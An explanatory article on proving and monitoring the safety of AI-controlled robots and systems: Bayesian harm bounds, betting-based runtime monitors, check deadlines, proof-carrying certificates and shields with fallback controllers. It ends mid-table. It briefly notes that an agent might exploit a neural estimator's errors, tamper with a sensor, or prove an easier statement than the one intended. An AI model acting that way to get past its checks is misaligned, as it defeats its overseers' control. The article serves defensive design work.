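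In a test on a random walk that should reach a target with a probability of at least 90%, the program sorted the parameter values into those for which some policy achieves this and those for which every policy fails at least 10% of the time. In two of three versions of the problem, it classified 87.5% of the parameter range, taking 83 and 177 seconds with the faster of two solvers. In the third, it classified 85% in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within 15 minutes.

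The policy in such a result may depend on the unknown parameters. Suppose a fire blocks one of a building's two exits. Whichever exit is blocked, some policy leads a robot safely out, but a robot that doesn't know which exit is blocked may choose the wrong one. Before relying on the result, an engineer needs either a way to measure the parameters or a policy that doesn't depend on them.

### Testing instead of proving

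An engineer could skip the certificate and run the system many times. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each run, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a million, this probability falls to 5% after about 3 million runs, so it takes that many runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 4.7 million. At ten minutes per trip, 3 million trips would take one robot 57 years, or 1,000 robots about three weeks.

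A much faster method is *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of harm by sampling runs from a model. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so the method works for models far too large for a table or a grid. Budde and colleagues report that it can easily beat exhaustive methods in competitions that accept statistical guarantees. But its result applies only to the starting points the engineer sampled, whereas a certificate covers every allowed starting point.

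More runs also don't make the simulator more accurate. If the simulated repairs cause harm 5% of the time and real ones 6%, a billion simulated runs will give a very precise estimate of 0.53% for a risk that is really 0.63%. Only data from real repairs can correct this.

### A bound from competing theories

With interval and parametric models, the engineer must still know the structure of the world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that has many rival theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The system starts with a *prior* probability for each theory and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior* probability as observations arrive. The posterior rises for theories that predicted the observations well.

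The method assumes that the theories can be listed and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Then 1 divided by the true theory's posterior is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

The system can discard very improbable theories. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the system never discards the true theory. As long as the true theory remains, the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

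For example, if three theories start with equal priors and $\delta$ is 0.05, then $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, so 0.016 works.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that a repair causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The average risk over the theories is 5.4%, but the bound is 20% because theory C's posterior is still above 0.016. If further data lower that posterior below 0.016, the bound drops to 6%.

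The method becomes more cautious as the list of theories grows, because each theory's prior gets smaller. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions and died if its reward exceeded a limit. There were 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence required $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. The agent often died when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the method blocked few actions. At intermediate values, the method performed about as well as averaging over the theories, which provides no such guarantee.

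If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works. The system multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the data aren't independent when an agent's actions change what it observes.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, such as how to limit the excess caution and calculate the posteriors for realistic theories. They expect to estimate the bound with neural networks, whose errors an agent might learn to exploit. As long as a sensor works, data can't distinguish the theory that harm has occurred from the theory that the sensor has recorded harm, so both theories stay on the list. The method can then treat tampering with the sensor as harmful if it is harmful under one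 of them.

### Betting against a certificate

Once a system is in use, its behaviour can provide evidence that a certificate is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor that collects this evidence by placing imaginary bets.

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After the step, it calculates a score

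$$W = \frac{\text{change in } V - \text{change allowed on average}}{B},$$

where $B$ is large enough that $W$ is never below −1, and multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda W$. If the certificate's condition on expected change holds, the average score is at most zero, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

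In one example, a robot starts at a distance of 10 from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 closer unless it slips, which happens with probability 1/4 and moves it 0.01 further away. The certificate $V$ is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. With $B = 0.02$, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero.

The real robot meets a hill that the model left out. In the worst case tested, it slips half the time at the steepest point. With a stake of 0.2, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.95. If the robot kept slipping half the time, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 70 steps. At the model's slip probability of 1/4, the wealth would typically shrink slowly.

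Across the three hills tested, the median delay before an alarm was between 441 and 670 steps, depending on the monitor's rule for setting stakes. On the gentlest hill, the robot still moves toward its target on average, but more slowly than the certificate requires, so an alarm doesn't mean that the robot is in danger.

The monitor sets its stakes by predicting the next score from past ones. It can weight all past scores equally, give more weight to recent ones, or give more weight to those from nearby states. Giacobbe and colleagues compared these methods on a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a simple feedback controller, with up to 32,768 observations per run.

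| Change to the real system | Steps that violate the condition | Alarms in 50 runs: equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, bursts of inflow on 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, bursts of inflow on 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
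| Controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Giving more weight to scores from nearby states helps when the condition fails only in certain places, as in the building. Elsewhere the certificate falls faster than required, which cancels out the evidence of the failure if the monitor weights all scores equally.

### Why silence is not proof

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and a missed violation can be much more likely. When the controller's feedback was 5% weaker, every step violated the condition, but all three methods raised no alarm in more than half of the runs because the violation was too small to distinguish from the noise. The number of observations that guarantees a given chance of detection grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average score. For scores between −1 and 1 and a well-chosen stake, a 50% chance of detection takes at most about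 3,000 observations if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and at most about 300,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

The monitor also tests the condition only in states that the system visits, so it has no evidence about the hill until the robot gets there. And if a fault's only effect is an accident once in a million steps, the monitor can't detect the fault before the first accident.

The docking robot shows how slow detection can be. If repairs cause harm 6% of the time, the expected value after a repair is 0.063, only slightly above the 0.06 in the table. Even with the best fixed stake, the monitor would typically need about 37,000 repairs to raise an alarm, and about 2,200 of those would cause harm. The table allows harm rates up to 5.7%, so betting directly against the model's figure of 5% would be faster, but it would still take about 3,000 repairs, about 180 of them harmful.

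## How fast a check must run, and what can be done beforehand

Operating data may not reveal a faulty model until after thousands of repairs, which is too late to prevent the first accident. To prevent it, a system must check what might happen next before it acts, and it cannot act until the check finishes.

### The time budget

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work out how far ahead such a check must look. Suppose a monitor observes a robot every $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the robot needs $h$ seconds to reach safety, for example by braking. With ten observations a second and two seconds to stop, the timing is as follows:

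- At 0 seconds, the monitor observes the state and starts a check.
- By 0.1 seconds, the check must finish. The robot relies on its result until the next one arrives.
- At 0.2 seconds, the next result is due. If it is bad, the robot starts to brake.
- At 2.2 seconds, the robot has stopped.

The first check must therefore cover all motion possible within 2.2 seconds, or $2\varepsilon + h$ in general, and must finish within $\varepsilon$.

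Observing less often makes the check harder. Suppose the robot can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. After 2.2 seconds, it can be up to $\frac12 \times 2.2^2 \approx 2.4$ metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. With one observation a second, the horizon is 4 seconds and the difference grows to 8 metres. The check must then cover a much larger region, which is more likely to include a person or a wall.

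Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several checks in parallel if each takes longer than the observation period $\varepsilon$. A check that takes up to $m$ observation periods must cover the next $(m+1)\varepsilon + h$ seconds. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $h = 2$ seconds, if each check takes 0.35 seconds, then $m = 4$. Four processors can start a new check every 0.1 seconds, and each check must cover 2.5 seconds. This works only if the longer horizon doesn't slow the checks down too much.

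### Why the average time is not enough

The guarantee requires every check to finish on time. A robot that runs ten checks a second runs 864,000 a day, so if one in 100,000 is late, about nine are late each day. A late check is not dangerous if a timer treats it as a failure and stops the robot, because the previous result still covers the $h$ seconds needed to stop. But the robot then makes about nine unnecessary stops a day. If the software instead waits for the late result, the guarantee no longer holds.

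Late checks may also be most common when the robot is in danger. Henzinger and colleagues note that their monitor needs more computation near the edge of the certified region. A low average running time can hide this, because most checks happen when the robot is not in danger.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, timed the software that decides whether a path-following robot can still recover. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so allowing ten times the average would have been far too little. Even the longest measured time is not a proven maximum, since a rare situation might take longer.

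Looking up a value in a fixed table or evaluating a polynomial always takes about the same number of steps, so engineers can bound its running time. A solver that searches or splits regions may take a thousand times longer on one state than on another. Jäger and colleagues note that some safety filters must solve a non-convex optimisation problem in every control period, and that the time this takes is hard to bound. One remedy is an algorithm that can stop at any moment and still return a valid, though looser, bound.

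### How long an action can wait

The satellite that Henzinger and colleagues studied receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. O-RAN, a set of standards for mobile networks, defines a "near-real-time" control loop in which software makes a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Roughly, a small drone adjusts its motors every few milliseconds, a self-driving car updates its planned path about every 0.1 seconds, and American grid operators typically send new instructions to power plants every five minutes.

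AI agents that manage a system through software can often wait longer for a check. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), agents that ran parts of a radio network made a decision every 5 seconds. Decisions took a median of 265 milliseconds to put into effect, and the whole loop, from observation to effect, took about 7 seconds. The researchers therefore required at least 8 seconds between changes, so that each change would take effect before the next. The software that settled conflicts between the agents added negligible delay.

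A check can use only part of the decision period. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) explains that making and carrying out the decision also take time, so only simple checks fit in fast loops.

The table below compares these periods with how long various checks take. The first two rows use the tests by Vertovec and colleagues, and the third uses those by Chatterjee and colleagues.

| Check | Time | Where it would fit |
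|---|---|---|
| Neural certificate on the whole region, with dReal | 11 to 30 minutes, or no answer | None of these settings |
| The same, with linear bounds | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes | Grid dispatch, in five of six cases |
| Finding a certificate for a finite model with 100,000 states | Usually under a minute | Grid dispatch |
| Recovery check on the path-following robot | At most 4.13 milliseconds | All except the drone's motors |
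| Evaluating a stored neural certificate | About 0.004 milliseconds | All |

The last figure is an estimate. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output needs 4,288 multiplications, and an ordinary processor can do about a billion a second.

### Dividing the work

Most of a safety proof doesn't depend on the present state, so engineers can complete that part before deployment. They choose the world model and the harm set, prove the general theorem, find a certificate and verify its inequalities on the whole region. During operation, the software determines the current state, evaluates the certificate there and compares the result with the threshold.

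Take the process $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ again, with harm at $|X| \ge 1$ and the certificate $V = x^4$. The offline proof shows that $GV$ never exceeds 0.000225. From state $x$, the probability of harm within the next $s$ time units is therefore at most

$$x^4 + 0.000225\,s .$$

With 10 time units left, the bound is 0.39% at $x = 0.2$ and 1.04% at $x = 0.3$. With a 1% threshold, the system passes at 0.2 and fails at 0.3. The online check takes a few multiplications and one comparison, however long the proof took.

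Determining the current state can be the hardest part of the check. If the sensor reads 0.2 with an error of up to 0.02, the software must use the worst possible state, 0.22, which raises the bound to 0.46%. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the readings, so that no known distribution describes the errors. The software may then be unable to evaluate its safety condition, however quickly it calculates.

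The bound above also requires the verified policy to stay in control. If an unverified AI system proposes the next action, the software can instead predict the state after that action and check whether a verified controller could take over safely from there. Jäger and colleagues use this approach.

### Stored regions

Jäger and colleagues' robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. Whether the verified controller can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends. Before deployment, a program divides the path's possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, it divides the robot's possible positions and headings into cells and keeps the cells from which the controller provably recovers without leaving the 1-metre strip. It also stores the longest recovery time.

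During operation, the software estimates the curvature of the path ahead and selects every stored curvature range that the robot might meet while recovering. The predicted state must lie in a safe cell for each of these ranges. Leaving out the other ranges gives the robot more freedom, since a state that is unsafe on a sharp left bend may be safe on a straight path.

Jäger and colleagues state that this also guarantees recovery when the curvature changes from one range to another during the recovery, but the cell proofs alone do not establish that. Suppose the robot starts in a cell that is safe for both a left and a right bend. While recovering on the left bend, it may reach a position from which it could not recover on a right bend. If the path then turns right, neither proof applies. The offline calculation could cover this case by letting the curvature vary over both ranges during a recovery,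 though fewer cells would then pass. The model also has no random noise, so the result is not a probability bound.

### Formulas with the numbers filled in later

When only the probabilities in a model change, a program can derive a formula for the probability of harm beforehand. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli proposed this for finite Markov chains in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011). The deployed system estimates the probabilities as it runs and substitutes them into the stored formula.

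For the docking robot that always repairs, let $d$ be the probability that it becomes degraded and $r$ the probability that a repair causes harm. If half of the repairs still return it to normal, solving the equations gives

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \frac{d\,r}{1 - 0.5\,d} .$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0.05$, this is the familiar 0.53%. With $d = 0.11$ and $r = 0.06$, it is 0.70%.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) recommends this approach for robots because time and battery power are scarce during a mission. It also notes that a formula makes it easy to see whether the result rises or falls with each parameter. Here the risk rises with both $d$ and $r$, so substituting their upper confidence limits gives an upper limit on the risk.

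The formulas can be long even for small models. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) analyses a financial service with 29 states. PRISM and Storm could not produce a formula within an hour. A new method that splits the model into fragments took 5 to 8 seconds for each of three properties. The resulting formulas contained 1,224 to 2,020 arithmetic operations and took 2 to 30 milliseconds to evaluate in MATLAB. Compiled code would probably be much faster.

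In *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi tested the approach on random models with 50 to 500 states and about 40 parameters each. Evaluating the formula took almost the same time at every size and was orders of magnitude faster than running a model checker. Deriving formulas for models with 100 states and up to 45 parameters took at most five minutes.

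The method works well only if few probabilities will change and engineers can predict which ones. It also becomes much harder when the model includes a choice of action. The docking robot has two simple policies, so the software can store a second formula, $0.1d$, for pressing on. Comparing the two formulas shows that, if $d$ is 0.1, pressing on becomes safer once $r$ exceeds 9.5%. But a model with 1,000 binary choices would need up to $2^{1000}$ formulas.

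Rounding is another problem. Filieri and colleagues derive the formulas with exact fractions but evaluate them in floating point, so the result isn't quite a proof. Safe rounding would fix this with little extra computation.

Certificates for continuous systems can contain parameters too. If the noise in the process above has strength $g$ instead of 0.1, the maximum of $GV$ for $V = x^4$ is $2.25\,g^4$. The bound for a start at $x = 0$ over 10 time units is then $22.5\,g^4$, which gives 0.225% for $g = 0.1$ and 1.14% for $g = 0.15$. A robot that measures stronger noise can immediately update its bound with this formula.

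### Rechecking only what changed

A formula cannot account for a change in the structure of a model, such as a new state or action. For such changes, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reuse earlier computation in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Their program stores the old list of states and the old best policy. After a change, it works out which states the change can affect and rebuilds only those. It then runs policy iteration, starting from the old policy wherever the available actions are the same.

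One of their examples is a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses. Before a device claims an address, it sends a fixed number of messages asking whether the address is taken. If the designer raises that number from four to five, the program only has to revisit states in which the device has sent about that many messages, and any new states that follow from them.

The savings varied widely. For one series of models with 8,000 to 592,000 states, total building time fell from 430 seconds to 44, but solving time fell only from 71 seconds to 66. If the series covered all 100 parameter values, each model took an average of about 1.1 seconds to build and solve. For address models with three to six million states, the best result cut solving time from 9,334 seconds to 4,218, which is still several minutes per model. The method could therefore help with grid dispatch, but not with a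 robot that decides ten times a second.

When the model changes, rechecking the old certificate is a faster first step than computing a new one. An upper-bound table is valid if every state passes its own test, so the checker only has to retest the states whose actions or probabilities changed. Suppose a cleaner wets the floor in one corridor, which affects 1,000 states out of a million. If the old table still passes in those 1,000 states, it proves the same bound for the changed model. The software needs a new table only if one of those states fails. The same applies to a continuous model divided into boxes, where only the boxes in the wet corridor need rechecking.

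### Verifying only the states ahead

When a certificate hasn't been verified on the whole region, the monitor by Henzinger and colleagues verifies it only on the part that the system might reach within $2\varepsilon + h$. The monitor stores the certificate, a model of the motion and the limits on the commands. It doesn't need the policy, because it allows for every command within those limits.

In the case study, one satellite approaches another and must stay in a safe region. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. The certificate is a neural network with ReLU neurons, each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. The network therefore divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one, so checking a piece requires only a small set of linear inequalities.

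At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within the horizon. If this region contains no unsafe state, the check ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a piece on the certificate's boundary, where the network's output is zero. It verifies that piece and then spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the reachable part of the boundary. If any piece fails, the system switches to a fail-safe mode.

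Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches, looking between 4 and 20 seconds ahead, and compared it with a full check by an existing tool, SEEV.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Full check | Monitor, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Valid, 50 seconds | 2.5 to 4.1 milliseconds |
| 4 × 8 | Valid, 253 seconds | 2.7 to 8.2 milliseconds |
| 8 × 16 | No answer after 2 hours | 2.8 to 8.6 milliseconds |
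| 16 × 16 | Invalid, 6 seconds | 3.1 to 10.4 milliseconds |

The monitor's checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds in every test, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. The monitor also found violations in a certificate after the full check had failed to determine in two hours whether that certificate was valid. However, the researchers report only average times, so the results don't establish that every step met the deadline.

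A longer horizon revealed more violations. For the largest network, the monitor found a violation in 5 of the 323 approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. An invalid certificate can still be correct everywhere a satellite goes on a particular approach, and the monitor lets such an approach continue, but the operator doesn't know beforehand whether the mission will be interrupted.

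This study doesn't include random noise either, though Henzinger and colleagues plan to add probabilities later. With Gaussian noise, no bounded region is certain to contain the next 2.2 seconds of motion. The monitor would have to choose a region that the system is very unlikely to leave and add the probability of leaving it to the bound. With noise of strength 0.1 and no drift, keeping that probability to at most one in a million requires a region that extends about 0.75 in each direction, which is most of the way from 0 to the harm set in the example above.

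### Proofs supplied with the action

The system that proposes an action can also supply the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea for software in 1996 as *proof-carrying code*. An operating system publishes a safety rule, and anyone who wants it to run a program must attach a proof that the program obeys the rule. The operating system only checks the proof. In Necula and Lee's tests on small programs that filter network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds and ran once per program.

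For an AI controller, the receiver would store the world model, the harm set, the general theorem and a checker. The AI would send a certificate with each proposed action or plan. It can search for the certificate while an earlier action is in progress, so the search doesn't have to fit into the waiting time. The receiver must write the statement to be proved, including the current state, because otherwise the AI could prove something easier.

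The size of the certificate then determines the delay. The verified checker for finite models needs a few seconds for about 100,000 states, so it could check only a few thousand in 0.1 seconds. A plan for the next few moves of a docking robot might fit within that limit, but a plan for a whole building probably would not. For a sum-of-squares proof with a matrix of 210 rows, a standard test for positive semidefiniteness takes about three million multiplications, or roughly 3 milliseconds in floating-point arithmetic. Exact fractions would take much longer. The receiver should reject certificates above a fixed size, since a very large one could make the check miss its deadline.

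### What forces work back online

If a delivery robot can be sent to any of 50 rooms, engineers can include the destination in the state and verify all 50 cases beforehand, so a new destination need not require a new proof. A new danger, however, changes the harm set. Suppose harm in the example with $V = x^4$ now begins at $|X| = 0.8$ instead of 1. The limit on $GV$ still holds, and only the lowest value of $V$ on the harm set changes, from 1 to $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The bound from $x = 0$ over 10 time units therefore rises from 0.225% to 0.55%, which the software can calculate at once. If the new danger lies where $V$ is low, such as a hole in the middle of the robot's usual route, the bound becomes useless and someone has to find another certificate.

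A changed model needs little online work if the engineers anticipated the change and stored a formula, a set of regions or a certificate that covers a range of values. The stored proof does not apply outside that range. For example, if the robot in Jäger and colleagues' study meets a bend sharper than any in the offline analysis, the software has no region to look up.

A retrained policy needs a new proof, but the robot can keep using the old policy while a data centre works on the proof for an hour or a night. This isn't possible if the policy learns continuously during operation, because its weights may change before any proof about them is finished.

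A certificate that applies to many policies avoids this problem. Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions by proving that every certified state has at least one suitable action, whichever policy is in use. Each new action then needs only a short test. For example, suppose a controller chooses the drift $u$ in $dX = u\,dt + 0.1\,dW$, and the certificate is again $V = x^4$ with the same limit on $GV$. At $x = 0.2$, the condition is

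$$0.032\,u + 0.0024 \le 0.000225 ,$$

so any $u$ of $-0.068$ or lower passes at that moment, whether it comes from the old network or the new one. If the controller holds the action for 0.1 seconds, the condition must also hold in the states that the system passes through during that time, so the software has to test a small region around 0.2 instead of a single point.

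## Deciding on each action: gates, fallback controllers and accumulated risk

A *gate* puts a test of this kind between an AI system and the equipment it controls. The AI system proposes an action, and the gate checks it against the certificate. If the action passes, the equipment carries it out. If the action fails, a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that engineers verified beforehand, chooses another action instead.

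The docking robot's certificate has the value 0.06 in the "degraded" state. If the AI proposes a repair, the expected next value is 0.053, so the gate allows it. If the AI proposes continuing, the expected next value is 0.1, so the gate blocks the action and the fallback controller starts a repair. The same gate works for any AI, including a retrained one.

### Simplex and the first shields

Engineers used this arrangement long before modern AI. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a backup controller can take over. Henzinger and colleagues describe the backup as a verified controller that overrides unsafe actions. Ammann hopes to certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

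*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to AI systems that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise try dangerous actions as they learn. Its gate, called a *shield*, can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Software builds the shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment and finding every state from which the system can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system within this set of states. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake while the car still has room to stop.

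In a driving simulation, a learner without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while one with a shield never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield prevented every violation of two safety rules without changing the learner's performance.

Under Gaussian noise, usually no action is certain to avoid harm, so such a shield would have nothing to permit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Let $r(a)$ be the lowest achievable risk of harm after action $a$. The shield permits $a$ if

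$$\delta\, r(a) \le \min_{b} r(b),$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For the degraded robot, $r$ is about 5.3% for repairing and 10% for pressing on. If $\delta$ is 0.5, pressing on passes, because half of 10% is less than 5.3%. But a robot that always presses on has a 1% risk from the normal state, which exceeds its 0.6% threshold. If $\delta$ is 0.6, the shield blocks pressing on and the robot meets the threshold. Nothing in the rule itself connects $\delta$ to the threshold.

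### Why a limit on each action is not enough

A fixed limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk when a system acts often. A robot that takes ten actions a second takes about $3.15 \times 10^8$ a year, so a limit of $10^{-6}$ on the probability that each action causes harm allows up to about 315 expected harms a year.

Dividing a yearly risk limit evenly among actions gives an impractically small limit for each one. If the probability of any harm during the year must stay below $10^{-3}$, each action is allowed about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. Confirming that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 years of operation without harm. An even split also ignores that most actions carry almost no risk and a few carry a lot. Under this limit, a degraded robot could never attempt a repair, even though repair is its safest option.

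A gate that accounts for later actions can still fail to limit the total risk. Suppose a trip has 20 junctions, and at each one the robot can take a shortcut with a 0.5% chance of a collision or a longer route with none. The limit for the whole trip is 0.6%. At each junction, the gate tests whether the robot could take the proposed route and finish the trip with a risk of at most 0.6% from that point on. Every shortcut passes, because the robot could take the longer routes afterwards, for a remaining risk of 0.5%. A robot that takes all 20 shortcuts has a 9.5% chance of a collision.

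The gate wrongly resets its allowance to 0.6% at every junction. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield also ignores the risk already taken, which they accept to keep the computation manageable.

### Carrying the allowance forward

A supermartingale avoids both problems because its value at each state bounds all the remaining risk. The gate only has to ensure that the expected next value is no higher than the current one. It can do this $3.2 \times 10^8$ times a year without dividing the limit among the actions. But if rounding lets the expected value rise by $10^{-12}$ at each check, these errors add about 0.0003 to the bound over the year, almost a third of a yearly limit of $10^{-3}$.

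The gate can also keep a running allowance $y$ that starts at the threshold $\varepsilon$. Before each action, it assigns an allowance to every possible next state, with 1 for harm, subject to two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{next}}] \le y, \qquad y_{\text{next}} \ge V(s_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $V$ is the fallback controller's certificate, so the second condition keeps enough in reserve for the fallback controller to take over. The allowance is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability of harm in the model is at most $\varepsilon$.

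At the first junction, the shortcut uses 0.5 of the 0.6 percentage points. If the robot gets through, its allowance is about 0.1%, and the gate blocks every later shortcut.

A running allowance can also permit more than a fixed table. When the docking robot first becomes degraded, its allowance is 0.06. A repair causes harm with probability 0.05 and returns the robot to normal with probability 0.5, so the allowance for "normal" can be 0.02, because $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.06$. If the robot then becomes degraded again, which has probability 0.1, its allowance can be as high as 0.2, and pressing on passes. A robot that repairs the first time and presses on the second has a total risk of

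$$0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.0055,$$

which meets the 0.6% threshold. A gate with the fixed table would have blocked this policy.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that works this way and proved that it keeps the total risk below the threshold. One test used a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, up to 1,000 moves per game, and a 1% limit on the chance of being caught in a game. In all their tests, the shielded learner met its limit throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner, but much more slowly when it had to cross a bridge over lava, because the most direct route was too dangerous. It earned considerably more reward than two standard methods that learn the safety constraint during training.

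### Spending the same allowance twice

Even if a gate records everything the robot has done, it has no information about what the AI would have done if chance had gone differently. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the east or west corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut with a 10% risk of harm and a longer route with none, and the limit on total risk is 5%. An AI that takes the shortcut in only one of the two corridors has a total risk of 5% and meets the limit. An AI that takes the shortcut in whichever corridor the robot reaches has a total risk of 10% and exceeds it.

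If the gate permits both shortcuts, it lets through the AI that breaks the limit. If it blocks either one, it interferes with an AI that would have met the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this form to prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can guarantee safety without interfering with some safe policy.

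They describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield is based on the assumption that the AI would have acted as safely as possible wherever chance didn't take it, so it permits both shortcuts, which together break the limit. A *pessimistic* shield is based on the assumption that the AI would have acted as dangerously as possible there, so it blocks both. A third kind permits as many choices as it can without breaking the limit, which here could mean allowing the shortcut in only one corridor.

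The gate must make such a choice before the run begins. If it decides on arrival, it can permit the east shortcut in the east corridor and the west shortcut in the west corridor. Each shortcut by itself uses the full 5% and is safe to permit, but permitting both allows a 10% risk. Heck and colleagues prove that updating a shield at every step can let unsafe policies through in this way. Their online shield therefore updates its list of permitted choices only between runs, so it blocks a risky choice the first time the AI proposes it.

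The shield with a running allowance avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the AI. Before the lift moves, the AI must state how to divide the 5% between the corridors. It can assign 10% to the east and nothing to the west, or the reverse, or it can assign 5% to each, which would let it take each shortcut half the time. If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, every safe policy has a division that the shield accepts. An existing AI that only outputs actions would need an extra component to choose the division.

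### What the fallback controller must be able to do

Blocking an action keeps the system safe only if a safer action is available. The fallback controller must therefore meet the bound from every state that the gate lets the system reach, including unlikely ones. From "degraded", the docking robot's lowest achievable risk is 1/19, or about 5.3%. If the gate assigned that state an allowance of 5%, no action could meet it once the robot got there. The gate must prevent this one step earlier by requiring $y_{\text{next}} \ge V(s_{\text{next}})$.

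The values in $V$ must be proved upper bounds, which ordinary value iteration doesn't provide.

Some shields lack this condition. The one by Brorholt and colleagues can reach a state where no action is safe enough, and it then permits any action nearly as safe as the safest one. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but the original bound no longer holds.

If a check times out, the fallback controller must take over immediately. Its action must be ready before the check starts and safe from every state the system could reach while the check runs.

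After a timeout, the AI can take control again as long as the gate doesn't reset the allowance. If the fallback controller moves the system from state $s$ to $s'$, the gate can set

$$y_{\text{next}} = V(s') + \bigl(y - V(s)\bigr).$$

The expected value of $V(s')$ is at most $V(s)$, so the expected allowance doesn't rise, and the AI keeps whatever it had to spare.

Stopping is often the obvious fallback for a wheeled robot, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a grid controller that switches itself off may cause a blackout. If the fallback controller depends on the same battery or camera as the AI, a single fault can disable both. The proof covers such faults only if the world model includes them.

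Engineers must also decide what happens when an observation contradicts the model. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, such an observation counts as a win for the system, and the shield permits every action from then on, because its guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. In a real system, handing control to the fallback controller and raising an alarm would be more cautious, although the fallback controller's proof may depend on the same model.

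### Gates that block too much

The most common practical objection to gates is that they block useful actions. Heck and colleagues measured this on four simulated tasks with an AI that pursued rewards and ignored safety. They limited the probability of harm to 20% and compared three shields: one that permits only the safest actions, one that permits any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's, and their own online shield.

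| Task | Harm without a shield | Safest actions only: allowed | Fixed margin: harm, allowed | Online shield: harm, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
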